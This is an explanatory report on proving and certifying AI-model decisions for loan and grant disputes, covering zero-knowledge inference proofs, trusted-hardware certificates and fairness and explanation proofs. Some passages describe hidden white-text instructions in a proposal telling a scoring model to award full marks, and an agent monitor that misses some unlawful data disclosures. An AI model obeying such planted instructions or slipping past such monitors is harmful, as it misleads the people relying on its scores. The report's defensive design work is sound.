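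In return, she gets strong evidence for claims 4 and 5, that the approved model gives this output for this input. The lender can wait until she complains to make the proof, if it kept the exact input and settings.

Sable can also help with claim 2 when a model picks its words partly at random. The random seed depends on a number sent by the person asking, so the lender can't run the model ten times on the same input and keep the result it likes. Solberg points out that a server could refuse a request for the chance of a better number next time, so users should count refusals. The lender in the example could also get a new seed by adding a space to the input text, because the seed depends on that text and the lender assembles it. To prevent this, the lender's rules would have to fix the layout of the text exactly or require the model to always choose the most likely word.

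### Proving a rounded model

Rounding a model's numbers to whole numbers changes its outputs. Solberg compared a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion weights, with the usual 16-bit version. On Wikipedia articles, the two predicted the same next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. The whole-number version scored lower on both tests: 81.8 against 83.2 per cent on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 88.0 against 88.6 per cent on school mathematics problems.

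So a lender can't decide cases with the ordinary model and then prove the output of the rounded one, because the two would give different decisions for some applicants, and the lender would have no valid proof of the decision it had sent. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, makes this objection to existing proof systems in general. He adds that a missing proof also leaks information, because whether the two outputs match depends on numbers inside the model that the lender wants to hide.

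The lender could use the rounded model for the decisions themselves. Solberg wrote software for this, and with one request at a time it ran slightly faster than a common 8-bit version of the same model. With 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79 per cent of that version's speed. This seems best for a lender that decides two cases a minute. But the lender would have to test and approve the rounded model, since test results for the original don't apply to it.

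Song proposes keeping the ordinary model and proving only randomly chosen parts of its computation, with an allowance for rounding errors. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, in every answer and still pass. Stricter settings take more work. Lowering the tolerated share from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. The method could help catch a vendor that routinely substitutes a cheaper model. It is poorly suited to the applicant's case, because changing "approve" to "refuse" in a 300-word assessment affects only one word, and Song says the system isn't meant to catch such small changes.

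### What the proofs cost

Matrix products account for most of the computation in running a model, but proving them with sum-check takes fairly little computation. Much of the computation in proving goes into committing to the intermediate numbers and proving the lookups. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a Sable proof covers 108 billion lookups and 117 billion committed numbers, 34 billion of which are weights.

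Long texts are especially slow to prove because a language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and each comparison needs its own commitment and lookup. Proving four 4,096-token texts together took 253 seconds, while proving one 16,384-token text, the same total length, took 398 seconds.

The early systems handled only small models or took many minutes. zkLLM, published in 2024, needed 803 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. The system in *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor to produce one for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports times for a toy language model with 250,000 weights and compares them with published figures for an older tool, ezkl. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues re-measured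 zkLLM on their own machine.

| System | Model | Hardware | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl | 250,000 weights | – | 237 s | – | 0.3 s |
| Jolt Atlas | 250,000 weights | Laptop (Apple M3) | 14 s | – | 0.5 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 16-core processor | 22 s | – | – |
| zkLLM, as re-measured | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One RTX 3090 | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
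| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion weights, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | One H100 | 223 s for all 24 | 19 MB each | – |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, and by default a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that should follow the text, while Sable proves the whole answer. Solberg finds that, per weight and token, Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM. Part of that difference comes from a newer chip, and zkLLM also keeps the weights secret, which Sable doesn't.

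These times were also measured on machines running nothing else. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a model was trained, mentions slowdowns of up to 70 times when other people were using the same hardware. But some designs let a provider spread the work. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof of a few kilobytes for each layer and links the proofs with hashes, so different machines can prove different layers at once.

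Generating a proof still takes much longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long for Qwen2.5-32B. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary installation needs to read the text.

### Opening one random path

Anchuri and colleagues bring the time down to milliseconds by checking only a tiny part of the computation. A network consists of layers of nodes. Each node computes one number, its activation, from the activations that feed into it:

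*a*(node) = *φ*(sum of weight × activation over all its inputs),

where *φ* is a fixed function. The full list of activations is the execution trace. Their protocol works like this:

1. The provider commits to the model's weights in advance.
2. It runs the model, sends the output and commits to the trace with a Merkle tree.
3. The verifier sends a random number, which selects one output node, then one of the nodes that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
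4. For each node on this path, the provider opens the activation, all the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
5. The verifier checks the openings against the two commitments and recomputes each node on the path.

Anchuri and colleagues check a whole path through the model. They first considered checking one random node, but two similar models often differ noticeably only in their later layers, so a check of an early node would usually pass even if the answer came from the wrong model. A path always includes late layers, and it ends at the input, which the provider can't change.

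On a machine with an RTX 3090, committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds and each opening took about 0.007 milliseconds, on top of the time to run the model. Checking the proof took 12 milliseconds. zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof on the same machine. The new proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

The method gains its speed by giving a weaker guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues define "other-model soundness", which covers a provider that runs a different model, gets a substantially different output and honestly commits to that model's trace. The evidence for it is experimental. They measured how far one model's activations were from what the other model's weights would give. For two image classifiers, the average gap along a path never fell below 0.07 in 176,100 tests. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights differ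 by only about 5 per cent, the average gap rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, though they tested only 25 texts.

A dishonest lender might also forge the trace. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways to do this, such as adjusting a language model's activations step by step until they fitted a false output. None came close enough to pass. But they also describe a simpler forgery that checking a single random path will probably miss. If the provider alters one node in a layer of *N* nodes, the path passes through that node with a probability of at most 1/*N*.

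Suppose the lender uses a small network whose last hidden layer has 64 nodes, and the approved model gives the applicant 7.1 per cent. The lender raises one of the 64 activations until the score is 9.1. Everything before and after that node is consistent, so only the altered node fails the check, and the verifier has a 1.6 per cent chance of testing it. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that for models with a yes-or-no output their guarantee extends easily to every kind of cheating, since the cheat can only flip the answer. That seems too optimistic, because this forgery flips the answer and usually passes. In a language model with 4,096 nodes in a layer, a verifier would need at least 12,000 paths for a 95 per cent chance of catching such a forgery.

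The protocol also reveals some weights and activations each time, and it needs a live verifier to pick the path. If a hash of the commitment picked the path instead, the lender could alter its forgery and try again whenever the path would expose it. To answer a complaint in June, the lender would have to log the commitment to the trace on 12 March and either store the trace or recreate it exactly. The trace in the timing test has about 50 million numbers, or 100 megabytes at two bytes each, so storing one for each of a million decisions would be expensive.

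Anchuri and colleagues think the method suits repeated audits and providers that face heavy penalties, which seems right. Repeated audits would almost certainly catch a lender that used a cheaper model all year, but one passed check is weak evidence that nobody tampered with application 4417.

### Two servers and a referee

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for two servers that disagree about an output. In the applicant's case, the lender could run one server and the escrow agent that holds its weights could run the other. If the agent re-runs the model and gets a different score, a court needs to know which score is right, preferably without having to run the model.

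Both servers commit to their traces, which list the activations in the order they were computed. Each entry contains a hash of all the earlier ones. Suppose the trace has 16 entries, and the servers agree on the input but not on entry 16. The referee asks both to open entry 8. If the entries match, the hashes show that the first eight are identical, so the disagreement starts later, and the referee asks for entry 12. If they don't match, it starts at entry 8 or earlier, and the referee asks for entry 4. After a few steps the referee finds, say, that the traces match up to entry 10 and differ at entry 11. The servers open the weights and activations that feed into entry 11, and the referee recomputes that one number.

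Each step halves the search, so a trace of 50 million numbers takes about 26 steps. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the referee always accepts the correct output if at least one server is honest. This guarantee is much stronger than the one from checking a random path, because the search finds the first false number even if it is the only one.

The two servers must hold the same weights, and their honest runs must match bit for bit. If rounding differed between them, the search would find that harmless difference and the referee might blame an honest server. If the lender and the agent collude, or both use the wrong income, the referee has no disagreement to settle.

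### A credit score and a language model

Full proofs already look practical for a small credit-scoring model. The toy model in *Jolt Atlas* is more complicated than a typical scorecard, and a laptop proved its output in 14 seconds. At that speed, one laptop could prove the lender's 1,000,000 decisions in 162 days. Many lenders use decision trees instead. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers proving that a provider trained such a model correctly, cites earlier work on proofs of decision-tree predictions.

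Rounding is less of a problem for scorecards. A scorecard that gives 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence already uses whole numbers, so the lender can prove that the exact model it uses produced a given score.

Secrecy may be harder to preserve, because a zero-knowledge proof hides only what the output doesn't reveal. If a scorecard multiplies each of 30 factors by a weight and adds the results, 31 applicants who pooled their data and exact scores could probably work out all the weights. The lender could avoid this by proving only that the score fell on the wrong side of the threshold, but then the applicant wouldn't learn how close she came.

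Cost is no longer the main obstacle to proving a large language model's outputs, at least for a lender of this size. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token Sable proof at 6.4 cents, so proving every decision would cost about $64,000 a year and keep three graphics processors busy. Proving only the roughly 6,000 decisions that people complain about in the earlier example would cost less than $400.

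Sable's bigger problem is that its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a few of the encoded weights, and anyone who collected about 19,000 of them could reconstruct the model. If the lender published a proof for every decision, collecting that many would take a week. Sable therefore suits open models, or an auditor bound to secrecy. Its proofs are also inconveniently large to send to a million applicants.

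FlashProve hides the weights. At its measured speed, one H100 could produce proofs for a million texts of 1,024 tokens in about 108 days. A proof of a single token is enough if the model answers only "approve" or "refuse", but it wouldn't cover a written assessment. An application with a full credit file could also easily run to more than 1,024 tokens.

The software is also very new. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes DeepProve, a commercial proof system for language models, as early-stage infrastructure that can't simply replace ordinary high-volume services. A lender that rents a closed model would also have to get the proofs from its vendor.

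## Certificates from secure hardware

Proving a language model's output takes dozens of times as long as producing it. A lender can get evidence much sooner if the chip that runs the model also signs a statement about the run. The applicant then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the lender's staff.

The signature comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor sealed off from the people who operate the machine. As Duddu and He (2026) describe in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, software outside the environment can't read or change the program inside, whose memory is encrypted, and the chip can give a remote user evidence that a particular program is running there. Intel's older SGX technology seals off a single program, while its newer TDX seals off a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run inside without changes. Nvidia's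 H100 graphics processor has a matching mode, which makes it practical to run language models this way.

### From the maker's key to the verifier

A hardware attestation works roughly as follows:

1. The chip maker holds a root key and uses it to certify the keys with which its chips sign. Anyone can look up the matching public root key.
2. When the sealed environment starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it. This hash is called the measurement.
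3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs the measurement and the number together.
4. The verifier traces the signature back to the maker's root key and looks for the measurement on a reference list of approved software.

The random number stops the lender from reusing last month's statement. If the model runs on a graphics processor, that processor must also sign a statement about its own software and settings. Otherwise, the lender could attach an ordinary graphics card that isn't sealed off.

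Suppose the lender's server starts at six in the morning on 12 March and its chip signs a hardware attestation. A regulator could use the attestation to confirm that the server started with the approved software. But the chip signed it hours before the applicant applied, so it contains nothing about her. The lender could have scored her on another machine, or changed her score from 7.1 to 9.1 after it left the sealed environment. The startup measurement may not even cover the model weights, since programs often read those from disk later.

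### Binding one input to one output

To get per-decision evidence, the lender needs a certificate that names her input, the model and the output. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, set out the basic form, which they call input-model-output attestation. A short program called a measurer runs inside the sealed environment. It hashes the model and the input as it reads them into memory, runs the model, and hashes the output. It then puts its results into a field that the chip's signed statement reserves for the program's own data. In simplified form, the certificate is

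Sign(H(measurer), H(model), H(input), H(output)).

The measurer should hash the files while reading them, because if it hashed the model file first and loaded it a second later, the lender's staff could swap the file in between.

The chip certifies only that a program with a certain measurement wrote the hashes, and does not check what they mean. The verifier believes that this model turned this input into this output because she knows that the program writes such a statement only after running the model. Somebody must therefore have read the program. In Laminator, the verifier keeps a list of approved programs and the kind of claim each may be used for, so a program approved for reporting a model's accuracy can't be used to certify a single output.

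The applicant's expert would hash her data and her score, compare both hashes with the certificate, and compare the model's hash with that of the approved model, all without seeing the weights. The certificate describes the run that took place, so a second run needn't give the same answer. A lender can use certificates with a model that picks its words at random, and needn't convert the model to whole numbers as Sable requires.

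Laminator can also certify tests of a model. One of its programs runs the model on test data, measures the difference in how often two groups, such as men and women, get a given outcome, and signs the result. If this certificate has the same model hash as the applicant's, she knows that the tested model decided her case, which she can't learn from an ordinary audit. She still needs someone she trusts to vouch for the test data.

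Duddu and colleagues timed six small models. The smallest has about 12,000 weights and predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, so it is closer to a credit-scoring model than to a language model. A prediction took 0.75 milliseconds, and the certificate added about 30 milliseconds, forty times as long as the prediction itself. At a million decisions a year, the extra time adds up to about eight hours.

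The chip's signature accounts for nearly all of the extra time. To reduce it, the program can create its own signing key inside the sealed environment, have the chip certify the key once, and then sign each result itself. The extra time for the census model then falls to 0.88 milliseconds. Across the six models, this version added between 17 and 117 per cent to the time for one prediction.

Language models take longer to certify because their weights are much larger. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combined Intel's TDX with an H100. A single answer from a model with 8 billion weights took 43.3 seconds with a certificate and 14.5 without. Measurement, which includes hashing the model, accounted for about 27 seconds of the difference. Certification added about the same time to a whole chat session, which took 256 seconds instead of 227, because measurement time hardly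 grew.

### Scoring a grant proposal

Bicakci's design for grant agencies uses these certificates, which would let an agency show that it used the scoring rubric it adopted while keeping the rubric secret. The design has no working version and no measurements. Bicakci chose secure hardware partly because he considered proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of weights. Sable's proof for a model of that size takes about a minute and a half, so an agency can now choose between proofs and secure hardware.

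The agency's published list of the approved model, rubric and prompt serves as the reference list, and it also includes the hash of the software that runs them. A proposal goes through these steps:

1. The agency hashes the original file, strips out anything a human reader wouldn't see, and hashes the cleaned text.
2. The sealed environment starts. The chip measures the model, rubric, prompt template, software and security settings and signs the result, and an independent service compares it with the reference list.
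3. Inside, the program checks that the cleaned text has the hash recorded in step 1. It joins the text to the prompt and the rubric, hashes the combined input, runs the model and hashes the output.
4. Still inside, it signs a bundle containing all four hashes, the hardware attestation, a timestamp and the output itself. The signing key exists only for that session, and the hardware attestation covers it.

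The agency cleans each proposal in step 1 because it can contain instructions to the model, such as white text on a white page telling it to award full marks. The agency records anything suspicious in a report that goes with the bundle, so an auditor can see what was removed.

The applicant gets her scores. If she appeals, an auditor or appeal board gets the bundle and can make five checks without seeing the rubric or the weights:

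| Check | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| The hardware signature leads back to the chip maker | A forged certificate |
| The measurement matches the reference list | The wrong model, rubric or prompt |
| The output matches its hash | Somebody changed the scores afterwards |
| The original file matches its hash | The agency scored a different or altered file |
| The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and predates the dispute | The agency produced the bundle after the appeal |

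Anyone who holds the bundle can make these checks. If the agency gave the bundle to the applicant, she could make the fourth check with her own copy of the file, which is better evidence than the agency's copy.

The cleaning happens outside the sealed environment, so the hardware's certificate doesn't cover it. An auditor has to repeat the cleaning and check whether it produces the same hash.

The five checks also wouldn't reveal extra runs, since each run would produce a valid bundle. The program could number its bundles so that a missing one would leave a gap, but the agency could reset the numbering by restarting the program.

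### Certifying an agent step by step

Suppose the lender gives application 4417 to an AI agent that is meant to fetch the credit bureau's file, score the applicant and email her the letter. A certificate for the model's last run would show where the letter's wording came from, but not whether the agent had fetched the file or what else it had done before then.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) certifies the whole task. It is designed for regulators who want to test agents before release, though the same record could be used in a dispute about one case. One model, the planner, reads the user's instruction and lists the tool calls it expects, in order. A second model, the executor, does the work. A monitor sits between the executor and its tools, and all three run inside the sealed environment.

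Each time the executor proposes a tool call, the monitor compares it with the planned call at that position. If the tool, the details or the order differs, the monitor blocks the call and records the attempt. If the call matches and passes the other checks, the tool runs and the monitor records the reply. The record for each model run contains hashes of the model's weights, input and output.

The monitor numbers the records and links them in a hash chain, like the one in a tamper-evident log, so the chip needs to sign only the final value. Signing takes about 4 milliseconds for the whole task. If several agents share the work, the signature also covers a hash of how their branches connect.

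The verifier then:

- checks the hardware signatures from the processor and the graphics processor
- recomputes the chain from the records
- compares the model hashes with the models the provider says it used
- checks every permitted call against the plan, and looks for a recorded block wherever a check failed
- confirms that every branch is there

If the chain is consistent but has no hardware signature, the verifier treats the run as unfinished rather than falsified. This prevents a crash halfway through a loan application from being mistaken for fraud.

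Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on simulated tools such as Gmail and Slack. The monitor blocked every call that departed from the plan. It was less reliable at deciding whether sending someone's data would break privacy law, a judgement for which KNOX uses another language model. With one of the three executors they tried, it let through 18 per cent of the unlawful disclosures. In such a case, the certificate proves that the judging model output "compliant", even though the disclosure was unlawful.

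The simulated tools returned placeholder replies, so the tests provide little evidence about messy real work. A plan fixed in advance also suits some tasks better than others. For example, an agent that asks for a payslip only when the bureau's file looks odd can't determine its next step until it has seen the file. The hardware signature also doesn't directly show that KNOX turned on its limits on the agent's use of the operating system. Duddu and colleagues plan to close this gap.

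KNOX's checks and signatures added less than 1 per cent to the running time. This excludes the one-time hashing of the weights and the overhead of the sealed environment itself. Duddu and colleagues put that overhead below 7 per cent, but one of the benchmarks they cite, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), found that an H100 handling many requests at once got through 11.5 to 20.2 per cent less work.

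Newer chips seem to lose less performance if they are set up carefully. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 per cent on Nvidia's B200 with a well-configured system and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. A lender that decides two applications a minute would hardly notice even a 40 per cent loss.

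### What the verifier has to trust

A certificate is reliable only if the chip maker's keys are secure. If a chip's signing key leaks, whoever has it can certify any result. Other leaks do less harm to the applicant. If the lender's weights leak from the sealed environment, for example, the lender loses a trade secret, but its certificates are still true. For important decisions, Bicakci suggests using chips from more than one maker, so that certification doesn't depend on a single maker's security.

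Whoever keeps the reference list must be honest. A lender that keeps its own list can add last year's model to it, and every certificate from the server still running that model will then pass. Publishing the list in a log makes such a change visible, but someone still has to check the log and object.

The measurement identifies a program but does not show that it works properly. A measurer with a bug might hash the applicant's data and then score someone else's, and the chip would sign the result. To rule this out, an expert has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with the listed measurement. That is a lot of work for one loan, but the same program certifies all million decisions, so a regulator could have it done once.

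Physical custody is the most awkward point, because researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated protections of this kind. Intel, AMD and Nvidia have treated physical attacks as outside the scope of these protections, and KNOX and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude them too. That is reasonable for a bank that rents a server and worries about hackers, but the applicant distrusts a party that may keep the server on its own premises.

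The lender could run the model in a cloud company's data centre, where the lender's employees can't touch the hardware. She would then have to trust the cloud company to keep them out, which seems less to ask than trusting the lender. A cryptographic proof avoids this problem because it doesn't need a trusted chip.

If she accepts all this, a certificate gives her strong evidence for claims 4 and 5. It also supports claim 1 for the output. If the lender puts the 8 per cent threshold inside the measured program, the certificate covers the automated part of claim 6 too. It doesn't help with claim 2, because extra runs can stay hidden, as in the grant design.

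### Who offers such certificates

Ansari examined what large AI vendors actually offer. His survey covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail and Amazon's Bedrock service more lightly, using their documentation as it stood on 22 May 2026. He rated twenty ways of overseeing AI models in use on a four-point scale:

- currently deployable: a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use
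- near-term: the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration
- requires R&D: important parts are missing, and the work may take five to ten years
- speculative: the idea exists only on paper

A second person rated seven of the twenty independently. The two agreed on five and differed by one point on the others.

Running a model in a sealed environment that outsiders can check is rated near-term. Certificates for each output and zero-knowledge proofs of inference are both rated as requiring R&D, and none of the four vendors sells either. Google and Amazon rent out machines with sealed environments, but neither uses them for the models it sells through its ordinary AI services. Ansari attributes this to the vendors' product decisions, not to missing technology.

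He also assessed each method against twelve kinds of adversary, defined by three levels of skill and four roles, such as the company that runs the model or the person who uses it. Certificates for each output were fully adequate against none and partly adequate against six.

His estimate of five to ten years looks too long for both methods. Anthropic has released FlashProve since he wrote. Laminator and the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues both produce certificates for single outputs on hardware that anyone can buy, so the main thing missing is a vendor that wants to sell the certificates. The sample also leaves out smaller specialists such as Confidential.ai, and it excludes Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service as too similar to the original.

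According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure cloud has a service that runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine, with a public policy stating which versions of the model, software and system prompt are approved. Customers can check that the machine matches the policy.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, takes a similar approach. As Apple described it at launch in 2024, the company records its server software in a public log and lets researchers inspect the software. The phone sends a request only to a server whose hardware attestation matches an entry in the log. Apple designed this check to protect privacy, and the phone performs it before sending the request. The user learns what kind of software will handle her data, but she doesn't get a signed record that ties her question to the answer and that she could later show a court.

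A lender that wants certificates now would probably have to build the system itself. It could rent a confidential machine, load its own scoring model or an open language model, and adapt Laminator's code, which is public. A lender that uses a closed model has to wait for the vendor to offer certificates.

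## What a verified computation does not show

Suppose the lender proves that its committed model gives the applicant a score of 9.1 per cent for the data on record, and a regulator confirms that this was the approved model. The applicant can then rule out that the score came from an outdated server or belongs to someone else. She still doesn't know whether the data was true, whether the employee who confirmed the refusal gave it any thought, or whether the model is fair and accurate.

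### Signed data can be false

A proof covers whatever data the lender put into the model, so the lender could produce an equally valid proof using the income of someone with the same name as the applicant. To show where the data came from, the lender can collect signed data from the credit bureau, her employer and her bank. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a format for this in its *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024). An issuer signs a set of claims about a person, and anyone who receives them can check the signature. The format has since become a full standard, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*.

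If the lender includes the signature check in its proof, the applicant knows that the model used the figure her employer signed. But W3C warns that being able to verify a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein".

Data can be authentic but false, and this can affect many people. The CFPB (2025) found that Equifax, a large American credit bureau, had given lenders inaccurate credit scores because of a coding error. Equifax had introduced "test code" on a server that produced real scores. NCLC (2025), a consumer law group, dates the fault to March 2022 and says that hundreds of thousands of people got inaccurate scores. If Equifax had signed the inaccurate scores, every signature would have been valid, and lenders could have proved that they used the scores correctly.

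People can dispute errors, but the same order found that Equifax, when handling disputes, deferred too much to the companies that supplied its data. A signature could make this worse if staff treat a signed figure as a correct one. The law requires a bureau to have "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" but doesn't guarantee accuracy, so a dispute about one false figure can turn into a question about the bureau's controls.

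Signed data can also be true but incomplete. An applicant might send a signed statement for her savings account and leave out the account with the overdraft. Comparing independent sources helps, for instance by checking that her bank deposits match the salary on her employer's signed statement. It doesn't help if both sources repeat the same mistake.

The lender must then turn the signed documents into features. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) observes that most research in the field assumes the data is already legitimate, and suggests developing proofs of where data came from and how it was prepared. With such a proof, the lender could show that it had applied a particular conversion program to the signed payslip. The proof would still be valid if that program read monthly income as annual. But an expert could find the mistake by reading one program,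 which is easier than checking a million forms.

### What a record of human review can contain

Software can record which employee opened an applicant's file, what the screen showed, how long the file stayed open and whether the employee changed the outcome. The employee can also sign the result. But these records don't show whether the employee thought about the case. If the file stayed open for 20 minutes, the employee may have been reading it carefully or may have been on the phone.

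*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) translates American guidance on how banks should manage their models into statements that a bank could prove cryptographically. The guidance says that someone independent of a model's developers must validate it. For this requirement, the paper proposes an ordinary digital signature combined with a proof, and notes that this takes little computation. It takes little because it establishes only that the validator signed, and the validator may have done so without testing anything.

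Some rules also require judgement. If the lender's policy requires employees to consider exceptional circumstances, a program can check that the comment box isn't empty, but not that the employee considered them.

Evidence from many decisions reveals more about human review than evidence from one. An employee who signs 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she has never changed an outcome, she is probably approving whatever the model suggests. An auditor could also slip 20 files with obvious mistakes into her queue. If she catches 19, her signature on application 4417 deserves more weight, although she may still not have read that file properly.

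### Why one refusal can't show discrimination between groups

A common measure of fairness between groups is demographic parity. Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, define it as an equal probability of a positive outcome for each group. In practice an auditor allows some difference *θ*, so for a loan the test is

|P(approved, given a man) − P(approved, given a woman)| ≤ *θ*.

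Both probabilities are rates over many people. Suppose two lenders each decide on 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 700 | 550 | 15 percentage points |
| Lender B | 700 | 700 | None |

If *θ* is 5 percentage points, lender A fails and lender B passes. But lender B still refuses 300 women, and the applicant could be one of them. A woman is 1.5 times as likely to be refused by lender A as by lender B (45 per cent against 30), so the applicant's refusal is very weak evidence about which kind of lender she is dealing with. Both lenders could give her a valid proof of the same score.

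A gap alone doesn't show that lender A treated women unfairly. The women who applied may have had lower incomes, and some other definitions of fairness compare only people who would have repaid. The auditor needs evidence about many applicants, whichever definition they use.

A lender can prove a fairness statistic without revealing its model. Uddin and colleagues did this for the gap in approval rates on 32,768 real American mortgage applications from 2022. They split the applications into 32 batches and proved the result for each in under four seconds. The combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap in their test data. An extreme value in the data that was really a special code distorted the fairness figure, and they dealt with this by publishing their data-cleaning rules. Without a check on how the data is cleaned, a lender could prove a meaningless figure.

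*FairZK* (2025) proves limits on a model's unfairness, which it derives from the model's weights and some summary information about the inputs rather than from a particular dataset. This took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights. The result concerns the model as a whole, so the applicant would learn nothing specific to her own refusal.

### A fairness certificate for one decision

Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly, and a lender can certify it for one applicant at a time. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, use a local version. Write *x*\* for the applicant's data, *f* for the model and *d* for a measure of how different two people are. The model is *ε*-individually fair to her if, for every possible person *x*,

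*d*(*x*, *x*\*) ≤ *ε* implies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*\*).

The measure *d* ignores sensitive features such as gender, so everybody whose other data is within *ε* of hers gets the same decision, whatever their gender. Her certificate states the value of *ε*, and a larger value is better.

Take a scorecard with two ordinary features, income and payment history, each measured in standard deviations from the average. It gives 3 points per unit of income, 4 per unit of payment history and 1 extra point to men, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. The applicant has 0.5 on both features, so she gets 3.5 points and a refusal. A man with the same data would get 4.5 and a refusal too. To find *ε*, the lender computes how far each of them is from the approval line:

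- for her, (5 − 3.5) / √(3² + 4²) = 0.3
- for the man, (5 − 4.5) / √(3² + 4²) = 0.1

The smaller number, 0.1, is her *ε*. A woman with 4.2 points would be worse off. A man with identical data would get 5.2 points and a loan, so the model isn't fair to her for any *ε*.

The same idea works for a neural network, but the boundary between approval and refusal is harder to find. The networks in *FairProof* divide the space of possible applicants into flat-sided regions, and within each region the network behaves like a simple scorecard. An algorithm starts in the applicant's region and checks the walls of that region and its neighbours, nearest first, until it reaches one where the decision changes. It does this once for each value of the sensitive feature and takes the smallest distance it finds.

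Proving the exact distance to a wall takes a lot of computation, so Yadav and colleagues use the distance to the infinite plane that contains the wall. That distance is never larger, so the certificate may understate the model's fairness but can't overstate it. The lender then proves in zero knowledge that it ran the search correctly on its committed model, and that the model gives the decision she received.

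Yadav and colleagues tested this on three standard datasets about income and credit. After some advance work, producing a proof took 1.17 to 4.90 minutes per decision, and checking it took seconds. For one of the credit datasets, the proof was only 43.5 kilobytes. But the networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of, for example, eight and two nodes. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of nodes, and the researchers say the method may not be practical for very large models.

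PANDA, a newer system described in *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), handles much larger networks. It proves that a decision stays the same for all inputs close to a given one, the property that *FairProof* computes for each value of the sensitive feature. PANDA calculates upper and lower limits for each node over all the nearby inputs and carries these limits forward to the output, instead of exploring regions. If the lowest possible score for "refuse" is higher than the highest possible score for "approve", every nearby applicant would be refused.

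PANDA took under six minutes for image classifiers with 2.9 million weights, compared with about 100 weights for the models in *FairProof*. It has three limitations:

- It proves the property for a rounded version of the model.
- The limits can be too loose to prove a claim that is true, so a missing certificate isn't evidence of unfairness.
- The tests used versions of the proofs that don't hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect full secrecy to increase the proving time by a small factor.

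A certificate of this kind also depends on what counts as a similar person. If lender A's 15-point gap comes from a stand-in for gender, such as length of employment, every woman it refuses could still get a valid certificate. Conversely, a lender that approved a random 55 per cent of each group would have no gap but would treat identical people differently.

The size of *ε* is also easy to misread. In a version of the scorecard without the extra point for men, an applicant with 4.9 points is 0.02 from the approval line. Her *ε* would be tiny even though the model ignores gender. Because *ε* depends on how close the case was as well as on any bias, she would learn more from a simpler proof that changing her gender alone wouldn't have changed the decision.

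### Proving that an explanation comes from the model

A lender legally required to explain a refusal could send a convincing explanation unrelated to its model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets the lender prove that it computed the explanation from the committed model by an agreed method.

They use LIME, a popular way of explaining a single output. Applied to the applicant, it works like this:

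1. Make up a few hundred applicants similar to her.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Fit a simple scorecard that approximates the model's answers, usually giving more weight to the people most like her.
4. Report the features with the largest weights in that scorecard, such as income and length of employment.

The lender could cheat by choosing convenient examples in step 1 or by running another model in step 2. To prevent this, it commits in advance to the model, the settings and a random number. The applicant sends another random number, and the two numbers together determine the examples. The lender proves the model's answer for each example. For step 3, it proves that the scorecard is close to the best possible fit, which takes less work than repeating the whole search inside the proof.

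With 300 examples, the proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and its size was at most 13 kilobytes. The neural networks were again small, with two layers of 16 nodes. If an applicant is far below the threshold, the model may refuse all 300 examples, which leaves no difference in outcomes to explain. A variant first looks for the nearest person the model would accept and explains the decision there, but its proof takes almost five minutes to produce.

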